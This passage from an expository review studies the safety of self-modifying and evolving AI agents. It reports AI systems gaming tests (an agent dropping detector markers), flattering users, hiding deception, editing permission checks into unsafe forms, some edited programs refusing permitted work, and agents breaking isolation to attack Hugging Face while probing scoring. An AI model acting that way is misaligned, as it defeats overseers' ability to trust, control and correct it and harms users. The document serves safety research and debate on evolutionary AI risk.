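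To study changes to weights, the team tested models that train on tasks they set themselves. One method, Absolute Zero, has a model alternate between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model that had trained on its own data gave fewer safe responses afterwards. The team repeated the training on two small models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps. Safety fell gradually, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training at the end raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training.

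This gives some support to the assumption behind Wang and colleagues' argument about vanishing safety, that models lose the parts of safe behavior their own training data no longer covers. But the models were small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their developers had not tried to preserve safety.

Memory can do similar damage without any change to the weights. The team let a coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, work through SWE-bench for three rounds and save the strategies it learned, then asked it to write harmful code. To test workflow changes, they ran AFlow, a program that rearranges the steps an agent follows, for 20 iterations with coding performance as the only goal. In both experiments they also tried a simple fix, adding a sentence or two to the prompt. They told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and not as rules, and they told a step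 in the workflow to pay attention to safety.

| Agent and measure | Before | After self-modification | After the simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

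Each fix won back only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

An agent can also learn from its memories to please people at their expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past successes pointed toward a bad choice, for example in sales or medicine. Leading models given these memories acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without them. In one case, an agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good feedback before.

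Experiments with hand-written memories show that this can happen, but not how often an agent's real experience would lead to it. A separate simulation let memories build up over 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings.

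The results on tools are alarming, but they show weaknesses in how models write and check code, many of which an agent that never modified itself would also have. Eight leading models wrote or reused insecure tools in 65.5% of cases on average. When the team hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models refused to adopt it only 7.28% of the time. A prompt that asked the model to assess safety first raised the refusal rate to 69.0%. Self-modification makes these weaknesses worse because the agent saves bad tools for reuse, but the experiments do not measure how much worse.

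The memory result has a related gap. The main comparison, between an agent with its saved strategies and one with no memory, does not separate the effect of what the agent learned from that of putting a long block of coding advice into the prompt. A third agent with equally long but irrelevant memories would help separate the two effects.

### Separating cause from chance

Language-model agents behave differently from one run to the next, so an agent that fails a safety test after modifying itself might have failed anyway. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) tries to address this by pairing every self-modifying agent with a twin that cannot change.

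Their benchmark makes an agent the personal assistant to a fictional user, with 89 files of emails, calendars, contacts, and financial and health records. In the first part of each of its 48 task sequences, the agent does ordinary jobs, gets feedback, and may update its operating instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. The researchers then freeze the agent and give it new jobs in which the lessons it has learned may no longer be appropriate. For example, an agent might learn that a user likes complete answers and later include private access details in a message to somebody who does not need them. Every job has a safe solution. The benchmark tests for breaches of privacy and for agents that apply a permission or rule outside its proper setting, state guesses as facts, or stop asking for authorization.

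A failure is attributed to self-modification only if the modified agent fails the safety test, its unmodified version passes the same test, and a language model judge gives at least 4 out of 5 to the claim that a particular earlier update led to the failure.

Tests with three recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, produced such failures for every model and every kind of update. But the modified agents also completed more of the later tasks in all but one combination of model and update. According to Das and colleagues, the agents' written reasoning differed in ways that a monitor could use to prevent unsafe actions with few false alarms.

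The design shows that useful updates can cause later harm, but its failure rates do not estimate how often this happens in normal use. The researchers chose safety tests that the unmodified agent had already passed, then had a program rewrite each test up to five times to find a version that the modified agent would fail and its twin would pass. They compare this to red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures. The twins' lack of failures is also partly a result of this selection.

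The search also makes chance harder to rule out. Suppose self-modification had no effect, and both agents failed a given test 10% of the time. The modified agent would fail while its twin passed in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of pairs. With five attempts at rewriting the test, the chance of finding at least one such pair would be 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. A language model judge has to exclude these accidents, and that judge, Kimi K2.5, is also one of the three models under test. Das and colleagues measure how accurate their judges are. A more direct check would be to delete the suspected update, leave everything else in place, and run both versions many times. If failures fell from 60% to 10%, say, there would be little doubt that the update had caused them.

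### Why a known failure can persist

A failure can persist after it is found. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, studied what happens next. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that decide whether an action is permitted, usually to make the programs run more efficiently. A separate record of each program's effects showed whether it had done anything unauthorized and whether it had done all the permitted work, so a program could not pass by refusing everything.

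The central problem is that an edit can work in testing but fail when the service later changes. For example, suppose a program checks permission before every action. An edited version saves the result and checks again only when the user's access token changes, which takes less computation and passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permission, which someone further up the chain can revoke without changing the token. The edited program keeps acting after the permission is revoked, while the original would still behave correctly.

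The researchers introduced changes of this kind after four generations of editing in each of 72 separate histories. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed every earlier test. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to refuse permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. Here the certificate went out of date because the program's environment changed, with no new artifact involved.

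Archives made the failure persist because they kept the scores that programs had earned under the old tests. In a second set of 48 histories, the researchers used parts of two real systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, to manage the search. In 22 histories, the system kept choosing the same unsafe program through 100 iterations, even though the archive also held a correct one. When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rules, the system switched to correct ones in all 48 histories. Further tests that the editors had never seen still exposed some failures, but far fewer. In the 60-iteration comparison, for example, 25 programs were unsafe with old scores and 3 with refreshed ones.

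Where in the loop the check happens also matters. Checking only the programs that serve as parents left unsafe programs running in 132 of 432 recorded cases, the same number as with no new check. Checking the programs that were about to run cut this to zero on the original tests, even when the parents were unsafe. Auditing the parent programs but not the deployed system may therefore do nothing to make that system safer.

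Another cause of persistence is that many loops keep the running program when it and all the proposed replacements fail the test. Zhang and colleagues compared this default with a rule that goes back to the original program. In tests on 42 failed programs, all proposals failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as editor and in 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Going back to the original restored safety in all of these cases, while keeping the failed program restored it in none. This result follows almost directly from the original being correct, but the faulty default is easy to overlook because the system appears to be rejecting bad changes.

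Repairs worked better when the editor started again from the original program than when it patched the failed one, though the size of the advantage depended on the editor. In the main experiments, loops that ran the full tests, or that went back to an earlier program that passed the current tests, ended with fully correct programs and kept more than 43% of the savings in running costs. This figure excludes the cost of testing.

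These programs are small, and a precise test can check whether each one is right. The original was also safe and fully functional, so it was an unusually good version to return to. By contrast, returning to the first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run would cut the share of tasks solved from 50% to 20%, and a developer under commercial pressure might hesitate. If a change in the rules makes every stored program unsafe, the remaining option is to stop. In a test of this case, pausing prevented harm until the editor found a program that passed.

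### What an auditor can reconstruct

The archive that preserved unsafe programs also makes an audit possible. The Darwin Gödel Machine records each archived agent's parent, exact code change and test scores. Hyperagents also published logs of prompts, tool calls and failed attempts. With records like these, an auditor can rebuild any ancestor exactly by applying the stored changes in order, then test it.

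This lets an auditor find the edit that introduced a fault. If the sixteenth agent in a lineage is unsafe and the starting agent was safe, the auditor tests the eighth, then the fourth or the twelfth depending on the result, and finds the responsible edit in four tests. The shortcut works only if the fault persisted once it appeared. Pelleriti and colleagues found that deleted lines often reappear later in a lineage, so a fault may come and go, and an auditor who suspects this has to test every ancestor.

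Testing the agents is more reliable than reading their changes. In the missing-markers episode, a comment in the new code described the change as a move to a structured format, which sounds like routine cleanup. The workflow that cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6% made three independent attempts at a task and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. A reviewer reading either change would have had no obvious reason to object.

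*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey that proposes a taxonomy, points out that the same failure in several descendants does not prove that they inherited it. All the agents in a Darwin Gödel Machine run use the same language model, so a weakness in that model will appear on every branch. An auditor can use the original agent as a control, as in SEABENCH. If it fails in the same way, the edits probably did not cause the failure.

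The taxonomy sorts the places where a safety-relevant change can lodge into five domains:

- the agent's lasting state, which includes its memories, skills, tools and workflows
- the model's weights
- the evaluation and feedback that decide which changes survive
- the computing environment, which sets the limits on what the agent can do
- the procedures that produce later changes, along with interactions among evolving systems

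Some of these domains have been measured more than others. Shao and colleagues cover the first two, SEABENCH covers the first, and the permission experiments test selection rules directly. Hyperagents is the clearest working example of the last domain, but its developers did not measure safety before and after self-modification.

Applying a lineage's stored edits always rebuilds the same code, but rerunning the whole process will take a different path. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents at random, and the team set its language models to a temperature of 1.0, so their output varies. Das and colleagues note that agents can diverge early even on identical tasks, and that small differences compound. As a hypothetical example, if each of ten edits had an even chance of recurring in some equivalent form, a rerun would repeat the whole lineage about once in a thousand tries.

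A rebuilt agent may not repeat what the original did, because its answers vary and the outside company that hosts its underlying model may withdraw it. Researchers can still use repeat runs to estimate how often a process produces a given kind of fault, but not to confirm that a particular incident happened the way the log suggests, so the log has to be complete at the time of the incident.

A developer whose agents change their own weights can save a copy of the weights at every step, keep all the training data, and go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. But nobody can read the difference between two copies as they can read an edited line. In the refund case, Shao and colleagues used the logs to find the interaction that had changed the agent's behavior, and a developer could delete that one memory. In the self-training case, the data contained nothing explicitly harmful and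 safety declined a little at a time, so there was no single cause to find or remove. A check on each step alone could easily miss such a decline. If every step lowered the rate of safe responses by a tenth of a percentage point, each loss would be too small to distinguish from noise, but the total after 200 steps would be 20 points.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents avoid this difficulty because they leave the weights alone, so their results on logging come from the easier case. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers expect later versions to rewrite the scripts that train the model. An agent's ancestry would then include training data as well as code. Gong and colleagues cite research in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that showed no visible sign of the trait. An auditor who removes an unsafe skill from the archive would also have to trace every model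 trained on the output of agents that used the skill.

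## Selection in the laboratory compared with selection in the market

Firms, users and competitors already determine through their choices which AI systems spread and which disappear, without an archive or a controller. This market selection would continue even if every laboratory stopped using open-ended methods. The risk a laboratory adds by breeding AI systems therefore depends partly on how dangerous market selection is by itself. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have disagreed about that danger since 2023.

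### Whether competition favors selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and armed forces will produce AI systems that deceive people and seek power. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers offer many different models, base new models on old ones, and imitate the models that customers prefer. The resemblance doesn't require exact copying, since even a model trained from scratch reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

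Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer fell behind as the web changed and lost users, and Microsoft moved to a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread to a rival's product, although browsers have no drive to reproduce.

Hendrycks argues that selection will favor selfish traits. He calls a system selfish if it helps its own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent has all the same options plus some profitable illegal ones, so it will tend to do better. He also expects companies to remove human checks on agents that have gone months without a mistake, since the checks cost money. Even if a few developers build considerate systems, he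 expects less considerate ones to outcompete them.

The lawbreaking example works only if enforcement is weak. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company $100,000 when nobody notices and costs it $400,000 when somebody does. If regulators catch 10% of cases, the shortcut earns $50,000 on average. If they catch 30%, it loses $50,000 on average, and the agent that never breaks the law does better. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could stop the competitive struggle, but says it would have to be unprecedented.

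Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also broad. An AI that takes over somebody's job often counts as selfish, even if its designers only wanted to save time. Selection probably favors systems that are selfish in this sense, but a mechanical loom would also count as selfish. His alarming conclusion is about deception and power-seeking, so he needs evidence that these traits help a product succeed even when customers would rather not buy products that have them.

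### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but so do the animals on a fox farm. They object that Hendrycks uses these conditions, which cover every kind of selection, to show that AI evolves, then draws his conclusions from wild animals. Male lions often kill their rivals' cubs, and this behavior spreads because the killers leave more descendants. When a dog attacks people, its owner often kills it or keeps it from breeding, so the same three conditions have produced obedient dogs.

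Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and discontinue, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. AI evolution also differs from wild evolution in that engineers make many changes on purpose, with some idea of what the changes will do. Companies borrow from each other, so one design can have parents in several unrelated lineages. New systems are often large redesigns rather than slightly altered copies. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several such dimensions, and Boudry and Friederich place AI well away from the wild end.

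They do not equate domesticated with safe. An army could completely control the reproduction of its AI weapons and still breed them for lethality, and some breeders have produced dogs that are dangerous to people. The reply to Hendrycks is therefore narrower than it first appears. It removes the presumption that selection produces selfishness, but safety still depends on what people select for and whether they can tell that they got it.

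One objection is that a clever AI could work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection risks assuming its own conclusion. This reply is the weakest part of their paper, because a variant can do well by misleading its evaluators without any wish to survive. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score after it stopped writing the markers that its detector looked for, and a selfish plan isn't needed to explain that. Harris's model of self-designing AI likewise requires only that evaluators reward appearances.

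Their fallback argument is that deception would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. However, in Eicher's simulations, average test scores barely differed between populations with many deceptive beliefs and populations with none, so designers who watched only the scores would have seen almost no sign of the deception.

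Boudry and Friederich also argue that commercial competition does not necessarily erode safety. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because airlines that neglected safety lost business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although early critics predicted that competition would wear down its safety standards.

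Aviation and nuclear power have advantages that AI lacks. Plane crashes are public, and passengers who choose an unsafe airline risk their own lives. A company that picks an AI agent because the agent bends the rules may never suffer the consequences, which fall on other people. Boudry and Friederich concede two further differences. Nuclear regulators can plan around known failures, such as loss of coolant, while AI can go wrong in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks.

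They respond to the last difference by noting that farmers bred plants for millennia without understanding genes, though new varieties of potato were sometimes poisonous. Not understanding how a system works does not by itself create a preference for selfish systems, but it makes such a preference harder to spot. This matters more if the system being bred, unlike a plant, may be hiding something.

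Boudry and Friederich share one of Hendrycks's concerns, that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. The two doubt that AI systems that escaped human control would necessarily evolve blindly, since intelligent systems could plan their own evolution. Planned evolution would hardly make people safer, though, because the AI systems would then set the selection criterion.

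### Breeders, ecosystems and imperfect control

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took a position between the two in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. They agree with Boudry and Friederich that control over reproduction is the dividing line. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception even among very simple programs, as it did in Tierra. Their new claim is that AI research is drifting from breeder scenarios toward ecosystem scenarios.

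The danger starts earlier than most discussions of AI risk assume, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Its example is the rabies virus, which has no intelligence yet manipulates the mammals it infects. An AI system that copies itself efficiently could likewise divert resources that people need, long before it matched their intelligence.

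They also argue that any imperfect restriction on reproduction selects for whatever gets past it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and conclude that human control over the copying of AI must be complete. The premise is correct, but it does not justify such a strong conclusion. As the spread calculation showed, an audit that misses most carriers can still stop a harmful trait, provided that no carriers are much harder to catch than the rest. Resistance spreads when some variants can easily evade the control, so an imperfect control can hold for a long time if it is hard to evade.

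Müller and his coauthors are more cautious than the publicity for their paper. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a popular account of the study in The Brighter Side of News, they acknowledge that current self-improving systems remain in sandboxes and that people still maintain them. They also consider the breeder scenario less likely than the ecosystem scenario to end in catastrophe.

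### The exchange of 2026

Boudry answered the paper at length in the online essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. *PNAS* published a condensed commentary. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*, which Boudry then answered in *What Does AI Want?* Both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close AI has come to uncontrolled evolution.

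Müller and his coauthors cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an innovative step toward an ecosystem, because its agents improve their own coding ability as well as their scores. Boudry replies that people chose both benchmarks, that scores on them largely determine which agents have offspring, and that no agent reproduces in the wild. He is right about this system, whose agents did not control their own copying.

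Writing a test does not give people control over what passes it. In the experiment with the missing markers, the researchers rewarded a trait by accident, much as an ecosystem might favor one without anyone intending it. But researchers who notice the problem can repair the test and run the search again.

Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. Müller and his coauthors think this resembles ecology more than breeding. A company might select for docility, but downstream platforms may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people still counts as breeding, as when thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan. He adds that people who want different things will select for different traits in AI, as they did in dogs, which makes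 it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type.

Boudry's point about diversity holds for traits that only some breeders want, but not for traits that help a system under almost every breeder. Suppose ten groups of users each select assistants for a different skill, and in every group an assistant that is hard to remove leaves 5% more copies per generation than one that isn't. The ten populations will diverge in skill, but in each of them the assistants that are hard to remove will grow from 1% to 99% of the population in about 188 generations. No user asked for this, and each chose with some foresight, but nobody was looking at the whole population.

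Whether to call this selection blind is partly a matter of words. Boudry would say that any harm still comes from human intentions, as with cigarettes that companies design to be addictive. That seems reasonable for a platform that deliberately breeds for engagement, but it explains less about the assistant that is hard to remove. Whichever term is used, a safety team needs to know whether anyone can stop the trait.

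Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits like milk and fur, which don't help an animal escape, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. People control animals through superior cognitive ability, and Müller and his coauthors argue that selecting AI systems for it closes the gap on which control depends. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have improved them for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control.

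Chess programs are a poor test of the claim because they can only move pieces on a board. Selection for ability at office work or software engineering rewards a program for understanding people or operating computers, which selection for ability at chess never does. Boudry says intelligence brings no desire to dominate, while his opponents say it brings the means to evade control. Both can be true, in which case a capable system with a badly chosen goal would be more dangerous than a weak one with the same goal, even if neither wanted power for its own sake.

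In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even a breeder scenario can go wrong, because evaluators will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, as breeders judge animals by their visible traits. Behavioral tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this is probably true and "not without risk", but says the same was true of all breeding until genetic engineering.

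The arithmetic supports the argument of Müller and colleagues. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tries. A system that does a million tasks a day could then still fail up to 1,000 times a day. A fault in an AI model also appears in every copy at the same time, whereas a dog that bites once in 1,000 encounters endangers only the people near it. Developers have one advantage over the old breeders because they can read the code in an agent's lineage, but they lose it when changes are made in the weights.

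Boudry thinks that current language models only appear to deceive. They learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where a person or a fictional character would deceive. Deception in the biological sense also requires a stake in the outcome. For example, false eyespots spread among moths when they help moths survive. Boudry argues that a model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone, and that companies retrain models caught deceiving, so deception currently lowers fitness. He also cites as evidence a report that successive models score better on alignment tests.

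Retraining punishes the deception that developers see, and Baker and colleagues' experiments, which Lo and Zhao cite, showed that strong pressure of this kind can teach a model to hide it. Better alignment scores are hard to interpret because the model may be deceiving people less or hiding its deception better. Success at misleading people can also affect which models survive, since companies compare versions on users' ratings and keep those that do well. In 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had done well in tests with users, then withdrew it because it was too flattering.

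Müller and colleagues cite two experiments, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) and *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026), and say that such abilities open the way to uncontrolled evolution, though they are not themselves products of it. The experiments remove one technical obstacle, but a feral population would also have to keep finding computing power, pass on variations and survive people's attempts to delete it.

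Müller and his coauthors asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals, while AI has had none. His comparison probably makes such a moment look further off than it is, because a language model can learn to write code or break into a server from its training data, before any feral selection begins.

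Boudry expects that some feral AI will eventually exist anyway, and that it will resemble computer viruses, which have kept defenders busy for decades without causing a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. In their reply, Müller and his coauthors point to cyanobacteria, which were not parasites but filled the air with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. Neither precedent gives a probability of catastrophe. Müller and his coauthors also appeal to the precautionary principle, which concerns how much effort an uncertain danger justifies.

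### Flattery at OpenAI

The best-documented case of users' preferences shaping an AI system in an unwanted way is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update released on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, along with changes to how the model handled memory and recent data. The model became sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear.

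Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have caused the problem. A review of one change at a time could therefore easily have approved all of them.

Before the release, OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that neither these tests nor the company's usual evaluations gave any warning, and that nobody had tested specifically for excessive friendliness. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI released the update because the test results were positive. It withdrew the update three days later. OpenAI's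 first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is close to what Hendrycks predicted. He lists merely appearing useful to the user as a trait that could help an AI spread, and here a signal from millions of ordinary choices favored responses that pleased people over responses that helped them, though nobody at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users. The episode also supports Boudry and Friederich, because a company that controlled every copy of the model noticed the bad trait and removed it within days.

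It is unclear how far this case generalizes. OpenAI used the ratings to adjust one model's weights, so this was training on users' reactions, not competition among separate products. Flattery is also unusually easy to notice, and many of the millions of people reading the responses could tell that the praise was absurd. A trait that pleased users just as much but was harder to recognize, such as hiding small errors, might have lasted much longer.

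### Descent among public models

No company holds OpenAI's position in the market for models that anyone can download. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They built family trees by linking each adapted model to the one its developer had started from, then compared developers' descriptions of their models.

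Related models in this population resembled each other, so traits are inherited. But two models adapted from the same parent were typically more alike than either was to the parent. Small random mutations would tend to make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. The pattern suggests that developers deliberately make the same kinds of changes, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

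The direction of the changes is less reassuring. Licenses drifted from restrictive commercial terms to more permissive ones, often in violation of the parent model's license. Documentation became shorter and relied more on templates and automatic text. The license changes support one claim by Müller and his coauthors, that a condition set by the original developer can disappear as other people pass a model on. However, a license is a legal text, not a behavior, and the study did not measure whether less safe models leave more descendants, which would do most to settle the dispute about markets.

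### Agents that left the test

The case for laboratory breeding depends on the laboratory being able to contain the agents it breeds. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and moved to contain them. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

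METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

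In this incident, a leading company failed to contain a large population of capable agents and took nine days after the attack began to establish what had happened. An evolutionary loop running ten rounds a day would complete about 90 generations in that time. The incident did not involve open-ended evolution, because the agents did not descend from earlier agents that had broken out and no archive kept the successful ones. It therefore cannot show that laboratory selection produces dangerous traits.

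The incident also weakens Boudry's picture of AI systems that stay idle until someone gives them a task. These agents had a task, and they went far outside their instructions in pursuit of a score. Doing so required neither a survival instinct nor thousands of generations of blind selection.

The message board matters to anyone who breeds agents because an auditor who traces a fault through a lineage assumes that traits pass from parent to child. If agents in the same generation can leave files for each other, a trick can reach every branch at once without appearing in any record of descent.

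### The two kinds of selection side by side

| | Laboratory loop | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often several generations a day | Months to a year for leading models, less for small adaptations |
| Population | Tens to thousands of variants in a run | Few leading models, but over a million public variants |
| Who sets the criterion | The developer, in a written test | Buyers, users, platforms and regulators, with no common test |
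| Who controls copying | A controller, if the agents cannot reach it | The company for hosted models, anyone for downloadable ones |
| Records | Complete, if the developer keeps them | Patchy, and getting shorter on Hugging Face |
| Withdrawing a bad line | Easy before release | Possible for hosted models, nearly impossible for downloaded ones |

Laboratory selection is better than market selection in every row that concerns control, but it is also faster, which is worse for safety. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through as many iterations in two weeks as a developer with six releases a year would in 13 years.

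Rare traits are more likely to appear in larger populations. If one variant in 10,000 acquires a dangerous ability, a run of 80 variants has a 0.8% chance of producing it, and a run of 5,000 has a 39% chance. A million public models would include about 100 with the ability. Small laboratory runs are therefore fairly unlikely to produce rare dangerous abilities, but this protection disappears as runs get cheaper and longer.

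Whether a model can be withdrawn from the market depends almost entirely on who holds its weights. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering model because users reached it through the company's own servers. Had the company published the weights, people who liked the flattery could have kept the model and built on it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to the *PNAS* paper, ask for what the market column lacks. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models, and to sign each variant so that it can be revoked. A laboratory loop could do this with little extra work, since it has to store parents and children anyway.

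### What laboratory evolution adds to the market's risk

A company that breeds agents in a laboratory will usually sell the winners, so the market then selects among agents that the laboratory has already selected. The table treats the two kinds of selection as alternatives, but the useful comparison is between a market whose products come from ordinary development and one whose products come partly from loops.

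A loop with a flawed test could help a harmful trait spread sooner in the market. The trait in the spread calculation took 25 generations to reach 10% of the population, or about four years at six releases a year. If a laboratory's flawed test has already raised the trait to 10% among the variants it releases, regulators and customers lose those four years, when they would have had the best chance to notice the trait while it was still rare.

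A loop can also reach designs that a market would never produce. A company that sells a worse product for several years usually goes out of business, so each step in a market generally has to pay for itself. A loop with an archive can go through worse variants on the way to better ones, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. This is the method's main attraction, but it can equally lead to designs that nobody would want.

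A fast loop is a problem mostly because it produces more variants than people can check. Most developers would read the changes in the winning lineage and let tests deal with the rest. Ordinary software teams also ship code that nobody has read closely, though less of it. But their programmers can usually say why they made a change, while an agent's explanation for its own edit may be wrong, as it was in the case of the missing markers.

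A laboratory can select for safety as quickly as for any other trait. A developer who had a good test of honesty could discard every variant that failed it and release nothing until the result was stable. Markets don't do this, because customers use the variants first and suffer the failures. A laboratory can also rerun the process to see how often it goes wrong, and keep an unaltered copy of each agent for comparison.

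All of these benefits require a test that measures what the developer cares about, and a controller and records that the agents can't alter. Where good tests exist, as in mathematics or chip design, laboratory evolution probably adds little to the risks the market already creates. For agents that deal with people, the tests are much worse, and a developer short of good ones will be tempted to rely on users' ratings, which the market supplies in abundance. That would be the worst way to combine the two kinds of selection, because flattery could spread as fast as the laboratory loop runs while the positive test results looked like progress.

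## Proposed safety measures and how far each has been tested

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed their safety experiments in 2020, before language models made open-ended search practical. Sheth and colleagues, along with participants in the *PNAS* debate, have since proposed measures for agents that modify themselves. Developers have built several of these measures, but mostly to get better scores, so there is more evidence that the measures can be built than that they improve safety.

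### Branching a run

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended search for a while, copying its complete state, and continuing each copy with a different random seed. If the copies end up alike, their shared history largely determined the outcome. If they diverge, a safety result from one copy is weak evidence about the others.

An archive makes the copying easy, but repeating the run is expensive. A full Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, so the 35 replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run in twelve would cost about $770,000. Running the first half once and forking 35 copies from there would reduce the cost to about $396,000, but it would miss differences that arise in the first half. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a related system, reports that cost limited its number of independent runs.

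The closest recent experiment restarted a search from the same seed. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let a fixed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly rewrite its own harness, the code around a model that manages its prompts and tools. Three runs began with the same 49 lines and saw the same tasks. Their average scores on unseen tasks were close, at 60.71, 60.99 and 60.23, but scores improved in every run on only two of the five benchmarks. On the other three, they rose in some runs and fell in others. Xu checked the results for cheating and confirmed none, but did not compare how safely the three agents behaved.

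A single run can also mislead people about why a method works. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) compares the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs with 2,000 simulated runs in which the average edit neither helps nor hurts. The reanalysis did not find that better agents make better edits. However, on Polyglot, agents that edited themselves produced a working child 75% of the time, compared with 23% for the fixed first agent.

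### Keeping the search away from dangerous regions

Some variants are dangerous even to test, such as a robot controller that would break the robot. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark to test whether a search algorithm can avoid them. The algorithm receives a map of niches, or categories of artifact, with some marked wanted and others forbidden. It succeeds if it finds good solutions in the wanted niches without ever discovering a good one in a forbidden niche. In a simpler version, the algorithm must find as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall.

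A search normally learns what an artifact does by running it. To avoid running forbidden candidates, it has to use their descriptions or similar artifacts to predict which ones are forbidden. Suppose a search proposes 10,000 candidates, 5% of them are forbidden, and a screen misses 1% of the forbidden ones. About five forbidden candidates would then be run. For a 95% chance that none were, the screen could miss only about one in 10,000 forbidden candidates.

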